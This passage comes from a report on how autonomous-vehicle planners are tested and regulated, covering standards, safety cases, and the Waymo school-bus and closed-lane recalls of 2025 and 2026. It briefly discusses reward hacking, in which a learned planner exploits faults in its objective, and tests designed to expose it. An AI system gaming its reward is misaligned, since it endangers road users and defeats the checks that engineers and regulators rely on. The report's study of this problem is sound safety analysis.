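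The test also does not count collisions that follow the first emergency, such as when the car swerves into the next lane and a vehicle outside the original conflict hits it, because predicting them would require estimating how other drivers behave. The test is therefore a poor check on how the planner trades lane keeping against clearance. A planner that leaves its lane too readily could do well, as long as it avoids the road user who started the conflict.

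Waymo uses the same list of scenarios for successive releases so that it can compare them. Other researchers let the planner's results determine what to test next. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) cites one such method, MOSAT, which uses a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm starts with random scenarios, keeps the ones in which the car comes closest to failing, changes them slightly and repeats. It can find failures that nobody thought of, but each release is then tested on different scenarios. It also needs a score for how close the car came to failing. If that score measures only the distance to a collision, the search will not target cases where the car blocks the road or crosses the centre line without a good reason.

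### What the standards ask for

A company also has to explain why its tests are sufficient, and several standards provide a structure for this. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur although nothing has broken. For example, a car may pass a cyclist too closely because its clearance weight is too low, even though all its software is working as written. According to Kusano and colleagues, developers following the standard should cover as many of the known hazardous scenarios as possible. A related standard, ISO 34502, lets them set a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or compare the car with a competent and careful driver. Both of these measure behaviour and do not directly assess the objective.

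UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI in road vehicles. A developer can include evidence about a cost or reward function in a safety case, but the format itself doesn't require it.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) describes a method developed at the University of York, with templates for the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning. In this version, developers must record the reward function in a log, which can help them find the cause if the trained system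 misbehaves.

The evidence that the system is safe still comes from its behaviour. A separate team writes the final tests, and the developers don't see the test plan while building the system. Imrie and colleagues recommend that the tests include situations that might expose reward hacking.

The demonstration of the method uses a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The vehicle's reward increases as it gets closer to the destination, and it loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

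| Test | Reached the destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Separate team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Separate team, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so under this method the developers must revise their plans. The passes are also less certain than they look, because a result of 60.8 per cent in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57 per cent. Similarly, an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones does not show that every trip stayed within the original requirement's limit of 20.

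The example also shows that after a formula is recorded in a log, someone still has to check that it matches what the designers meant. The published reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so as printed it gives the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The formal version of the requirements swaps the codes for arriving and crashing, so as printed it requires a crash in at least 60 per cent of trips. The results suggest that the software used the intended versions.

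### The law at the end of 2026

Regulators are moving towards safety cases too. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after deployment. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that they must submit a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

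The rules exist both as UN Regulation 185, which binds the countries that apply it, and as a global technical regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt into their own law. The United Nations (2026) gave notice of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it will not be in force at the end of 2026.

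The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This lets manufacturers choose how to show that a car drives competently and carefully. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that would let them use either a reference-driver model or a behaviour-based approach. The guidance was still a draft that autumn, with a vote expected in March. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation.

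The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. Before approval, a manufacturer must document its safety concept, tests and results, and show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which means no more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account any available data on crashes and on the performance of careful drivers. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many self-parking vehicles a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

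Some of the EU requirements restrict the trade-offs a system can make. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It must also not put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its passengers. An inspector could look for such weights in a hand-written cost function, but they might be impossible to find in a learned one. Staged tests could cover only a few of the possible cases.

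The regulation also requires the car to give the highest priority to protecting human life and to avoid disrupting traffic. Taken literally, the first requirement would make a car slow down for even the smallest reduction in risk, which is the same problem that strictly ranked rules have. The regulation doesn't specify how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, so the manufacturer has to decide.

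Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Vehicles need authorisation before they can legally drive themselves. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of May 2026 there was no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. Some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, says in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the United States is expected to begin considering adopting the global rules into its own law but can decline to do so. In October, NHTSA submitted a document to the UN group that includes the safety case among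 its "potential chapters" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but this creates no duty for manufacturers.

China is preparing mandatory standards for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and for cars that never need a person to take over within their operating area. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the standards will be more detailed than the global rules. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) reports that drafting had finished by late June 2026 and the standard was awaiting approval. It includes standard test scenarios, which make cars easier to compare, but manufacturers who know the scenarios in advance can tune their planners to them, as researchers have done with benchmark scores.

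### A safety case for a learned objective

None of these rules, as described, asks for a separate argument about the planner's objective. A manufacturer could still write one. Its main claim might be that the learned objective does not lead the car to take unreasonable risks in its service area. Four smaller claims would support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The objective covers everything that matters for safety | Engineers searched for missing features and added those they found | hazard analysis, new test situations, incident reviews |
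| The weights accept no more risk than an agreed limit | The objective prefers the safer trajectory wherever the limit requires it | people's choices between trajectories, calculated crash rates at which driving and parking score the same |
| The planner does not exploit faults in the objective | Long training and deliberate searches produced no unwanted driving | scenario tests, searches for failures, reviews of ordinary driving |
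| The car on the road uses the objective that engineers tested | Every change to the objective leads to new checks | software version numbers, training logs, repeated tests |

Good record-keeping can support the last claim, and the EU rules already require incident records to identify the software version that was driving. Tests can only partly support the claim about exploits.

The claim about weights is harder to support because it needs an agreed limit. "As safe as a careful human" is a standard for the whole car, and an engineer can't use it to work out how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone.

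It is hardest to show that no important feature is missing. Waymo's engineers had years of test data and a systematic way of listing conflicts, but a quarter of the events they reviewed were missing from their list. If that share fell towards zero in later reviews, it would be good evidence that the list was nearly complete, but Kusano and colleagues report only one review. Even a complete list of conflicts would not guarantee a complete list of features, because a scenario can include a blind bend that no feature accounts for.

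### Rare trade-offs

Critics of purely behavioural testing argue that it is weakest in the rare situations where driving safely means giving up progress, which is where the objective matters most. If a planner makes a dangerous trade-off once every 5 million miles on average, a million miles of testing has only an 18 per cent chance of including one.

Scenario tests can miss it as well. Suppose that, at the hidden driveway from the Tartu reward calculation, the planner approaches at 10 m/s instead of slowing to 5 m/s, and a car pulls out and blocks the lane 10 m ahead. The planner responds in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the car at 4 m/s. From 5 m/s, it would have stopped in less than 4 m. An attentive person driving at 10 m/s who needed a second to respond would hit the car without having braked. If the test starts both at the same speed, the planner therefore does at least as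 well as the person and passes.

The planner mistakenly approached too fast before the emergency began. A model of how people respond to emergencies doesn't include the decision to slow down beforehand. Waymo's comparison may share this weakness to some extent, because in the pedestrian scenarios an earlier change in the car's braking also changed when the model driver began to react.

Grouping scenarios creates another gap, because a planner can make up for a collision that an attentive person would have avoided by avoiding one in the same group that the person would have had. Waymo's 35 groups contain about 370 scenarios each on average.

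Developers reply that no company relies on a single test. Kusano and colleagues describe their test as one of many, alongside hazard analysis, hardware tests, simulated deployments and road driving with safety drivers, and they add new situations to it as they find them. They also argue that testing every variation is impractical, since covering all the possible appearances of objects could alone require hundreds to thousands of times as many scenarios. Developers can add that testing the objective directly also covers only the situations someone thought of, and that a car with a perfect objective can still crash because it fails to detect something.

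These are good reasons to keep testing the driving, but they don't justify leaving the objective unchecked. Anyone with the published terms can calculate in minutes that the Tartu reward accepts too much risk at the hidden driveway. Finding the same fault through test miles could take years, and a planner with the fault might still pass a scenario test. The calculation is impossible if the objective is a large neural network, but engineers can still compare the network's scores for a fast approach and a slow one.

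Regulators rely on monitoring after deployment to find what the tests miss. The EU rules require the car to record when it intentionally starts to cross a lane line, but it has to keep that record only if, within 30 seconds, it makes an emergency manoeuvre, collides, abandons the lane change or triggers the crash recorder. A car that regularly passes cyclists with 15 cm to spare but never touches one might not have to keep any record of those passes.

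## What recalls and crash data from deployed fleets show

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the regulator NHTSA. No company could do that much driving before deployment, so the fleet's record can reveal faults that the scenario tests missed. Some of these faults appear in recall filings. In a software recall, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and sends out new software, and the car rarely has to return to a garage.

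### The school-bus recall of December 2025

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety driver approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to where children were getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

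Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

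The features were older than the August release. The planner must already have prioritized moving out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it in some circumstances, but the two had not conflicted under the old predictions. A high-ranking rule against blocking traffic can fail in the same way in a queue at a red light. Waymo did not say whether its software implements this priority as a weight, a rank or separate logic.

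This fault would have been hard to catch with the checks described so far. The miles driven before August showed no sign of it. A safety case that requires new checks whenever the objective changes would not have helped, because the engineers had changed the predictions rather than the objective. The drive past the bus would also have passed a collision-avoidance test, since the car hit nobody.

Monitoring on the road worked faster. Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September and dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and a safety committee approved a fix on 30 October. The update reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

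The fleet drove two million miles a week, or about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November, and was cited about once every 1.5 million miles. A million-mile road test of the new release would have had only an even chance of producing a citation. Violations were probably more frequent than citations, because police and school districts don't see all of them.

### Violations after the fix

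On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to stop operating near schools, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

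Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then, Austin had counted five more incidents in November. Those incidents are weak evidence against the fix, because the update did not reach every car until 17 November.

The later evidence is stronger. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to formally review whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

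The update may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came about 50 weeks after that. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85 per cent of them would have come after the fix. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by about four-fifths. School holidays and the changing size of the fleet complicate this estimate, and NHTSA may also have counted incidents from before September.

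NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

At least one later incident unfolded differently from the one in the recall filing. A Waymo car in Austin stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan and then drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). If the operator made a mistake, changing the planner's priorities would not have prevented it.

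The recall removed one cause of a behaviour that can have several. A car might pass a stopped bus because it misjudges who is blocking whom, fails to detect the stop arm, or receives bad advice. The update passed Waymo's validation before release, and that validation may have been sound for the fault the engineers had found. To show that the cars now stop for buses, Waymo would have needed to test them in many kinds of encounter and count failures from any cause.

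### Closed lanes on freeways

A 2026 Waymo recall bears more directly on lane keeping. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles.

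When cones close a lane, its painted lines stay in place. A car centered in the closed lane and pointing straight along it has no lateral offset or heading error, so the usual lane and heading terms would not penalize its position. It also has plenty of room on both sides, and may have more clearance than in the open lane if the workers are further down the road. The objective therefore needs a feature for whether the lane is open, which the perception system has to detect.

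Waymo said the software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a fault in how the planner ranks dangers. Changing the weights or ranking would not have fixed the second, because the planner had no information about the danger.

The remedy addressed both by improving recognition, giving construction zones more priority over other hazards and slowing the car when it might be in one. Waymo reported the defect on 12 June, according to NHTSA. It began the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

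The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after another fix, a software update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

The dates in the published accounts don't quite match. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, a day before the update. These entries may be among the first eight incidents, or they may be the ones that the recall documents date to 9 November. If they were among the first eight, the update clearly failed to prevent a repeat; otherwise, it's unclear whether it did.

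California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident behind the decision, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to do so.

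Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, its second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. The state's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had not finished a remedy, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. This hard constraint works however the planner scores trajectories, but it also rules out every safe freeway trip.

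The June remedy corrected both the recognition and the priorities, but cars were entering closed lanes again within about three months. The remedy may still have helped. The first recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the second also covers the sixth, and the autumn closures may have looked different from the spring ones.

A second recall filed the same day concerns police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing it.

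### Crash rates next to human drivers

Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recalls don't contradict that crash rate, because Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault that led to a recall or from the closed-lane entries in the autumn.

How much the 95 per cent figure proves depends first on the number of crashes behind it. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 2. That is 95 per cent fewer, but a count of 2 could easily have been lower or higher by chance. These are the 95 per cent confidence intervals for two invented cases, if the human rate is known exactly:

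| Crashes expected from human drivers | Crashes by the fleet | Reduction | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 95% | 82% to 99% |
| 200 | 10 | 95% | 91% to 98% |

Even the smaller sample would be strong evidence of fewer serious crashes.

The choice of human benchmark can affect a comparison more than chance does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quoted two human crash rates, one per 829,000 km and one per 24,800 km, which differ by a factor of more than 30. A fleet with one crash every 200,000 km would crash about four times as often as drivers at the first rate, but only about an eighth as often as drivers at the second. A fair comparison needs similar roads and the same definition of a crash for the fleet and the human drivers.

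Underreporting is less of a problem for serious crashes, because people rarely leave them unreported. Waymo's own figure is a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes against the human benchmark. If the benchmark were twice the true human rate, the reduction would still be 90 per cent. The benchmark would have to be 20 times the true rate to cancel out the reduction, and an error that large would be hard to miss.

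Conclusions about deaths are much harder to draw. If the fleet had kept adding two million miles a week after July 2025, it would have reached about 240 million miles by the end of November 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's method requires, but those miles would span many software releases. The release behind the school-bus recall was in wide use for only about nine weeks, so it would have little effect on a long-run average even if it had been dangerous.

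A crash rate is also a poor measure of the risk from rare events that usually end harmlessly. At the 2025 pace, the eleven closed-lane incidents happened over about 11 million miles, or one per million miles. If one entry in 100 killed a road worker, closed lanes alone would cause about one death per 100 million miles, nearly the overall American road death rate, but if one in 10,000 did, the deaths would equal only about 1 per cent of that rate. Eleven incidents without a collision are too few to show which is closer to the truth. They only make it unlikely that more than about a quarter of such entries end in a collision of any kind.

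Crashes that enter the statistics can be just as hard to interpret. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Even if the car braked well once the child appeared, it may have been going too fast past a row of double-parked cars, as in the hidden driveway case. The crash statistics record one minor-injury collision whether or not it was.

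### Which part of the system failed

The recalls are better evidence about Waymo's validation than about any one objective. Waymo tested its software and still released versions with these faults, but its filings only sometimes indicate whether perception, prediction or the objective was responsible. One of the clearer cases is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), where Waymo reported that a car on a faster road might detect water that could be too deep to cross and slow down, but not stop. The fault was therefore in the car's response to the water, not in detecting it.

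| Recall | Waymo's explanation | Where the fault probably lay |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | New predictions made the car move out of a bus's way | prediction, together with a wrong priority |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | The car slowed for deep water but did not stop | planning |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Other hazards came first, and/or the car did not recognise the zone | planning, perception or both |
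| Closed lanes, November 2026 | The car failed to recognise and avoid the closed lane | unclear |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | Something hid the officer from view | unclear |

The first case, and possibly the third, involved a wrong priority, which gives some support to people who want the order of safety rules written down where engineers can check it. But a written order would not have been enough by itself. A reviewer might well have approved a rule that the car must not block buses, and that rule caused trouble only in combination with the new predictions.

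The record also depends on what outsiders notice. NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation because of a media report, and school districts and police supplied many of the later cases. A car that passes a stopped school bus breaks a well-known law in front of witnesses, but few people would report a car for passing a cyclist too closely.

US federal regulators also tend to examine a system only once it is on the road. One day after Tesla started offering rides in its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, NHTSA began investigating whether the car complies with federal rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). The investigation concerns the missing equipment, not how the car's planner drives.

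Regulators can ask for much more than companies publish. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let the agency calculate violations per encounter. For each incident, NHTSA also requested video alongside the car's planned paths and its predicted paths for other road users, with a short explanation of the decision.

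Those records could show whether a car's software misinterpreted the scene or interpreted it correctly and still chose to go. They might not show why the chosen path scored better than waiting. None of the letter's twelve requests is specifically for the cost, reward or ranking the planner used.
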